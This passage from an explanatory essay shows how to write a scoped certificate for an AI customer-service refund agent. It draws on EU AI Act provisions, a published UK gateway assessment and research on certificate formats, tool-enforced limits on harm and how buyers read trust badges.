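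An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The National Law Review reported the change in July 2026.

Most of the provisions refer to the system's *intended purpose*. Article 3 defines this as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as described in its instructions, technical documentation, promotional materials and sales statements. A provider that advertised a high-risk system as safe in "real-world business environments" would therefore find it hard to argue that the intended purpose was narrower. No private certificate described here has a comparable rule.

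The provider must also deal with *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, meaning use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. An example would be employees using the refund agent to settle suppliers' invoices. Under the Act, a provider can't deal with predictable misuse just by forbidding it in the instructions, whereas a vendor under Common Criteria could assume that customers follow the guidance.

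Under Article 9, the provider has to test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it defined beforehand and that suit the system's intended purpose. This partly answers Levy and Perl's complaint that the Act doesn't state how often a system may fail. The Act leaves that number to the provider, who can choose a lenient one but has to choose it before seeing the results.

Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant and sufficiently representative. The data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, as far as the intended purpose requires. If this article applied to the refund agent, its vendor would struggle to justify 5,000 scenarios in English for a retailer that accepts messages in any language.

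Under Articles 13 and 15, the instructions given to the buyer must declare the system's accuracy, the metrics used to measure it and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they must also describe performance for particular groups of people. The refund agent's provider might report failure rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5% for the three tested kinds of request and add that nobody had tested other languages. Neither article requires a margin of error, so the provider could declare the 5% without mentioning that it came from only 200 scenarios.

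Customers also have duties under Article 26. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must follow the instructions. If it controls the input data, it must also make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. These duties resemble the customer responsibilities listed in a SOC 2 report, but they are legally binding.

The Act requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, its version of a material change. This is a change made after the system goes on sale or into service that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented do not count. The American approach to medical devices is similar.

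A customer can also legally become the provider. If the retailer adapted its refund agent to rank job applications, it would take on the provider's duties under Article 25, because the new purpose would make the system high-risk.

Under Article 44, a certificate from a *notified body*, an independent assessor designated by a member state, can last at most five years for AI in products under other safety laws and four years for the uses on the Act's list. Renewal requires reassessment, and the notified body can restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements. Four years is a long time for a language-model agent; in Hsu and colleagues' example, the claim about a bank's coding agent lasts one month.

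For most uses on the list, however, no such certificate will exist, because the Act lets the provider assess its own system. A buyer who sees a declaration of conformity should check whether an independent body took part. In ISO/IEC's terms, a self-assessment is first-party evidence, even when the law requires it.

### A report that grades each claim

A November 2026 assessment of a British product comes closer to describing exactly what the assessors examined. FIOR sells a gateway that identifies AI agents, controls their permissions and blocks unauthorised actions. NCC Group, a security-testing company, assessed the gateway with a method from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* describes the published results.

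Under this method, assessors review the vendor's evidence and grade each claim as met, unmet, in doubt or resting on an assumption. According to FIOR, NCC Group evaluated 72 claims and found none that was unmet or rested on an assumption. One was in doubt because FIOR had not satisfied the assessors that people with disabilities could securely install, use and maintain the product. A certificate with a single overall result would probably have left out this doubt.

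The findings apply only to version 26.2, and later releases need a new assessment. According to Biometric Update, assessors look at how well a product defends itself against attack. They don't establish that all its advertised security functions work, or that it stops every kind of harmful behaviour by agents. A retailer that wanted the gateway to block improper refunds would need other evidence that it does. Products that complete the process may carry an official label, but the assessment is not a certification.

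Publishing the details also let outsiders compare them with the vendor's marketing, which they could not have done with a label alone. FIOR said that no information leaves the customer's systems. But the assessment report documents outbound connections to a control system that FIOR hosts, and doesn't specify what data they carry. Biometric Update concluded that FIOR's statement needs clarification.

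The same grades would work for parts of the refund agent. An assessor could mark "the refund tool rejects payments above $200" as met after inspecting the code and trying a payment of $201. The claim "the agent follows the refund policy in every language" would be in doubt, and "the model's provider announces every change" might rest on an assumption. But "met" is too coarse a grade for a failure rate. If an assessor marked "the agent wrongly pays no more than 2% of disputed refunds" as met, they would also have to state how many disputes the evaluator tested, where those disputes came from and how much confidence the result supports.

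## Writing a claim limited to what was tested

A claim about a failure rate needs more than a grade. Researchers have proposed several forms for such a claim, but each omits something a retailer buying the refund agent would need.

### Proposed forms for a claim

Bhardwaj and colleagues define a certificate as having three parts, (L, A, S). L is a lower bound, at a stated confidence level, on how often the whole system succeeds. A is the set of assumptions behind the bound. S is the scope, meaning the mix of tasks, the model versions and the arrangement of agents that produced the result. The certificate applies only within S, so it does not cover another mix of tasks or a newer model.

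The bound depends on what the evaluator ran. If every agent in a chain attempted the same tasks from start to finish, the evaluator can count the successes directly. If the evaluator has results only for parts of the chain, the bound has to allow for every way the failures might coincide, which usually makes it weaker. The evaluator may use the direct count only after declaring that the whole chain ran, so someone who forgets the declaration gets a needlessly weak certificate instead of a false one. The same principle would suit every field of a certificate, with an empty field counting as "not tested".

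This definition gives the claim a number, unlike Hsu and colleagues' confidence levels. But it leaves out an expiry date, the customer's duties, and work that is permitted but untested. Both ways of calculating the bound also assume that the tasks are drawn independently from one fixed mix.

Lin and colleagues propose an *evaluation contract*, which lists what people must specify before treating records of a system in use as evidence about its performance. The second column applies the contract's five requirements to the refund agent.

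| What the contract specifies | For the refund agent |
|---|---|
| The capability, and an outcome that represents it | Following the refund policy, measured by payments that the policy did not allow |
| The opportunities to fail | Requests in English |
| The conditions of use that the claim covers | This retailer's customers and mix of requests |
| How people record and classify events | Reviewers check sampled conversations against the policy |
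| Who has the data, who chose the comparison and how independent they are | The retailer holds the logs, and the certifier draws the sample |

The row on opportunities can change the result considerably. If 550 of the 5,000 test scenarios ended in a refund, the 22 unauthorised refunds are 0.44% of requests but 4% of refunds. Both figures are correct, and a vendor who is allowed to choose between them afterwards will probably advertise the lower one. Lin and colleagues therefore want evaluators to state the claim before deciding what data it needs. They wrote the contract for comparisons between systems and call it conceptual. It doesn't require a numerical bound, a confidence level or an expiry date.

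A claim also needs records that could prove it wrong. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim auditable when it specifies in advance the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of these. The verdict can be that the records support the claim, contradict it, or can't settle it because a necessary record is missing.

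In Zhao's hypothetical example, a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway recorded four from the same account. The signature shows that the entries are authentic, but not that every email has an entry. Zhao cites an experiment in which checks on a log kept by an agent's harness detected none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness revealed all 28. For refunds, the payment company's log could be the outside record.

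Zhao's rule works best for claims about every action, which a single exception can contradict. The claim about the refund agent concerns a rate, so its rule has to allow for some failures and for chance. Zhao does not address sampling and has not yet tested the method.

### The refund agent's certificate

The sample certificate below combines these ideas, and everything in it is invented. A vendor might prefer to replace it with one sentence: "This agent is certified safe for enterprise customer service." The last column lists conclusions that a reader could draw from that sentence but not from the full certificate.

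| Field | Specimen entry | Conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Model version 4.2; instructions version 14; order lookup and refund tool, both version 3; no memory between conversations; the refund tool rejects payments above $200 | The certificate covers the vendor's other agents, or this one with a newer model |
| Property | With 95% confidence, no more than 2% of English requests in the expected mix lead to a refund that the policy of 1 November 2026 does not allow | "Safe" includes privacy, politeness and correct answers |
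| Declared region | Customers' order questions and refund requests, in any language, with photographs or PDF receipts, up to 20 messages | Staff may use the agent for other work, such as suppliers' invoices |
| Tested region | English only: 4,000 routine queries, 800 disputed refunds, 200 messages with documents | The evaluator tested everything the retailer permits |
| Test dates and method | 9–20 November 2026; the evaluator wrote the scenarios, ran each once on a copy of the order database and checked every payment against the policy | The figures come from real customers |
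| Result | 22 unauthorised refunds in 5,000 scenarios; an estimated 1.06% of English requests in the expected mix (95% interval about 0.5% to 1.6%) | The agent makes no mistakes, or fails at the raw test rate of 0.44% |
| Untested share | 5% of expected requests, or 5,000 a month, in other languages; no result | The 1.06% applies to all 100,000 requests |
| Bridge assumptions | Live requests of each kind fail as often as the scenarios did; the agent behaves the same way outside tests | The tests alone establish the live failure rate |
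| Records | The payment company's log of refunds; the retailer's log of conversations | The buyer has to take the vendor's word |
| Customer's duties | Check 1,000 random English requests a month; tell the certifier before changing the policy or configuration | The vendor alone keeps the claim true |
| Exclusions | Disclosure of personal data; organised fraud; messages in other languages; any use outside the declared region | A property or use that nobody mentioned is covered |
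| Changes that end validity | A new model, policy, instruction, tool or permission; documents in more than 20% of a month's requests; 20 or more unauthorised refunds in a monthly check | The certificate lasts until its expiry date whatever happens |
| Expiry | 31 May 2027 | The certificate is permanent |

The two numerical triggers follow from the 2% limit. If messages with documents replaced routine queries until they made up 20% of all requests, the estimated failure rate on English requests would rise to about 1.3%, and the upper end of its interval would be just under 2%. If the share of messages with documents rose much above 20%, the tests would no longer support the claim.

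If the estimate is right, reviewers should find about 11 unauthorised refunds in the monthly check. They would have a less than 1% chance of finding 20 or more, so false alarms would be rare. If the true rate were 3%, they would find at least 20 in about 98% of months.

The conditions don't change what the tests established, and this specimen certificate still covers 95% of the retailer's expected requests. A buyer may object that so many conditions make a certificate useless. That might be true of a certificate that covered only routine queries, if the shop's customers mostly send photographs. The shop could learn this from the stated scope, but not from the one-sentence version.

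Stopping vendors from choosing an easy scope is harder. If the refund agent's vendor excluded messages with documents, the estimated failure rate on the English requests still in scope would be about 0.3% instead of 1.06%, with no change to the agent. *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do* (Sifat and Alam, 2026) describes similar behaviour on eBay, drawing on a study by Hui, Jin and Liu. When eBay based its Top-Rated Seller badge on measures such as shipping times, sellers learned the cutoffs and adjusted their effort to stay just above them.

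The buyer or the certifier should therefore use the operational profile to set the scope. The certificate should also state the share of the workload it covers next to the failure rate, because a failure rate of 0.3% on 80% of requests is a different result from 1.06% on 95%. The certifier can also set a separate failure limit for each kind of request. Hsu and colleagues would deny a certificate to an agent that failed any required safety condition, however good its average. With a limit of 3% for every kind of request, the refund agent would fail on documents.

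Vendors may not always gain from vague certificates. Shapiro and Vu (2025) model two competing sellers whose quality buyers cannot observe. When buyers care only about the average outcome, less accurate certification reduces the sellers' profits because it makes good and bad products harder to tell apart. The reduction is smaller when buyers weigh losses more heavily than gains. This result comes from a theoretical model of a simple market, so a buyer should still check who chose the certificate's scope.

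### Three grades of statement

The refund agent's evidence could support three kinds of statement, and each needs different evidence.

| Statement | Evidence it needs | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **What happened in the tests:** "The agent made 22 unauthorised refunds in 5,000 English scenarios." | The scenarios, transcripts, scoring rule and a record of the configuration | A recount |
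| **An estimated rate for a stated workload:** "No more than 2% of this retailer's English requests lead to an unauthorised refund, with 95% confidence." | All of that, plus a measured operational profile and support for the bridge assumptions | A random sample of live requests with a clearly higher rate |
| **A limit on harm:** "The agent cannot pay more than $200 in one refund." | The refund tool's code, the agent's credentials, a list of every route to a payment, and attempts to break the limit | One payment of $201 |

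The statement about the tests needs no bridge assumption because it is not a forecast. It remains true after the vendor replaces the model, but it may then be of little use. The retailer most wants the estimated rate, which needs the most support. In the specimen, the evaluator wrote the scenarios instead of sampling them from live messages. Until the retailer's first monthly checks, the 2% therefore depends partly on the evaluator's judgment that the scenarios resemble what customers send.

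The tool rejects the payment in every case, so the limit on harm doesn't depend on the mix of requests, the customer's language or whether the model recognises tests. Hsu and colleagues propose certificates of this kind for platforms on which a company's staff build many agents. They want the software to make prohibited actions unavailable, not just against the rules. A single counterexample from any agent on the platform would disprove the claim. The claim covers only containment, so a platform could hold such a certificate even if its agents did poor work.

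Under *AESP* (2026), a design for agents that make payments, a person signs a certificate listing what the agent may do, the largest amount of each asset it may move on its own, and when the certificate expires. The maximum amount limits harm only if the payment system checks it before every transaction.

The retailer can also cap the total refunded each day. If the refund tool enforced a cap of $20,000 a day, the retailer could lose at most $620,000 in a 31-day month. This is much more than the estimated loss on English requests, where 1,010 unauthorised refunds could cost $202,000 at $200 each. But the cap covers messages in every language and holds even if the estimate is badly wrong, so both figures are worth stating.

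Limits on harm also help answer the objection that agents change faster than certifiers can assess them. When the model changes, the claim about the failure rate no longer applies, but the refund tool still rejects a payment of $201. The retailer could lower the daily cap and keep the agent running while the evaluator repeats the tests. If the vendor changes the model every two weeks and an evaluation takes three, every estimated failure rate will be out of date before the evaluation ends. The buyer then has to rely on limits enforced by the tools, or insist that the vendor keep each version running for longer.

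Software can detect some changes. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) describes a certificate that contains a *hash*, a short value calculated from the agent's list of tools. If the list changes, the hash no longer matches and the agent loses access. For closed-source tools, the hash covers only a public description, such as the name, version and interface, so a supplier could change a tool's code without changing the hash.

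*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* would also tie a certificate to the agent's code and model version, so any change to either would invalidate it. As another possible safeguard, Hsu and colleagues suggest automatically revoking the certificate every so many days unless someone confirms it with fresh information.

### Checking a certificate against the buyer's own workload

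Suppose a furniture shop with 40,000 requests a month is considering the same agent. The shop first compares its planned configuration with the one tested. If it would use a different model version, instructions or refund policy, the certificate does not apply and the test results are only background evidence. If the configurations match, the shop lists the kinds of requests it receives and looks up each one on the certificate.

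| Kind of request | Share | Requests a month | Status on the certificate | Expected unauthorised refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine queries | 40% | 16,000 | Tested | 16 |
| Disputed refunds | 20% | 8,000 | Tested | 80 |
| Messages with attached documents | 30% | 12,000 | Tested | 600 |
| Messages in other languages | 4% | 1,600 | Permitted but untested | 0 to 1,600 |
| Changes of delivery address | 6% | 2,400 | Outside the declared region | No estimate |

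The tested kinds make up 36,000 requests, with about 696 expected unauthorised refunds, a rate of 1.9%. This is below the 2% limit, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.9% to 3%, because most of the expected failures come from documents and the evaluator tested only 200 of those. The shop also exceeds the certificate's limit of 20% for messages with documents. It can use the failure rates for each kind of request as evidence, but it cannot rely on the certified 2%.

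The shop can test further, but another 800 document scenarios with the same failure rate would narrow the interval only to about 1.5% to 2.4%. That still would not support a 2% limit, so the shop would have to accept a limit of 2.5% or have an employee approve refunds in conversations with documents. It is better to work this out before signing the contract than after paying for the tests.

The shop can **block** a use. The agent has no tool for changing an address, and the shop should not add one under this certificate. The shop can send those 2,400 requests to employees instead. At five minutes each, they would take 200 hours of staff time a month, which the shop should count as part of the agent's cost.

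Or the shop can knowingly **accept** the risk of a use. Messages in other languages could cost up to $320,000 a month if every one led to a wrong refund of $200. A separate cap of $500 a day on refunds in those conversations would limit the loss to $15,500 in a 31-day month. The shop should record who accepted that risk, why, and when they will review the decision, so that people can later tell the risk wasn't overlooked.

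### Confidential details

The shop needs the failure rate for each kind of request to do this calculation, and a vendor may regard those rates as confidential. The vendor could disclose them to serious buyers under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the scope, the main result and the untested share. It doesn't need to publish the scenarios, because doing so would spoil them for future tests. Hsu and colleagues suggest publishing a cryptographic commitment to confidential test material, which lets others verify later that the material hasn't changed. They leave open which other details can remain private.

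*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes attaching to an agent's action a short mathematical proof that the action satisfies a formal rule. In some versions, the person checking the proof never sees the private data. The refund agent could prove that a payment was below $200 and that the order was within the return window, without revealing the order. The method works only for rules that can be written formally, so, like the guards described earlier, it could not judge a customer's photograph.

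Some details in the certificate could also help attackers. It can report how many tricks worked and how long the testers had, while the vendor keeps the working tricks private until it has blocked them. The untested share is harder to handle, because a fraudster who reads that nobody tested other languages may start writing in Polish. Hiding the gap would not protect the retailer for long, since anyone can test the agent with a Polish message. The retailer should block or cap refunds requested in untested languages before the certificate becomes public.

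### What readers take from a badge

Many people will see only the badge. Sifat and Alam report that fewer than 1% of eBay buyers looked at the detailed ratings on sellers' profile pages. eBay didn't explicitly tell buyers about the badge's new criteria, so buyers inferred what it meant from their own experience. The badge influenced them more in markets where eBay's measures tracked customer satisfaction more closely.

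People also interpret the same approval differently. In interviews for *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty*, many cancer patients took approval by the US Food and Drug Administration to mean a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Others thought it meant the drug "helps most people" or was better than standard treatment. Official drug information may not correct such mistakes. *Communication of anticancer drug benefits and related uncertainties to patients and clinicians* found that European prescription information does not let patients distinguish drugs with meaningful benefits from those whose effects are still very uncertain.

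Even a literal label can mislead. *Deceptive Marketing 101*, from an American consumer group, warns that "Non-GMO" on one food seal does not mean "GMO-free". Seals can also make people suspicious. In an online experiment with 757 participants, *Why So Skeptical?* found that scepticism about website seals increased mistrust of the provider and made people feel less protected.

Another problem with AI labels is that their subject is unfamiliar. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers have mostly designed audit documents for regulators and experts, and that telling the public about an audit remains difficult. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025), which reports interviews about AI labels, found a trade-off between simplicity and complexity, and mixed preferences between labels that companies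 award themselves and labels from third parties.

The eBay result suggests putting the most important limits on the badge itself, because most readers won't follow a link to find them. The refund agent's badge might read: "Refund decisions in English. At most 20 unauthorised refunds per 1,000 requests in the tested mix. 5% of expected requests untested. Valid until 31 May 2027 unless the system changes."

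These studies mostly concern consumers and patients, and professional buyers may read more carefully. A certifier can test this by showing the badge to a dozen purchasing managers and asking whether it covers a Polish customer's refund, a supplier's invoice and next month's new model. If several answer yes to any of these, the certifier should rewrite the badge before issuing it.
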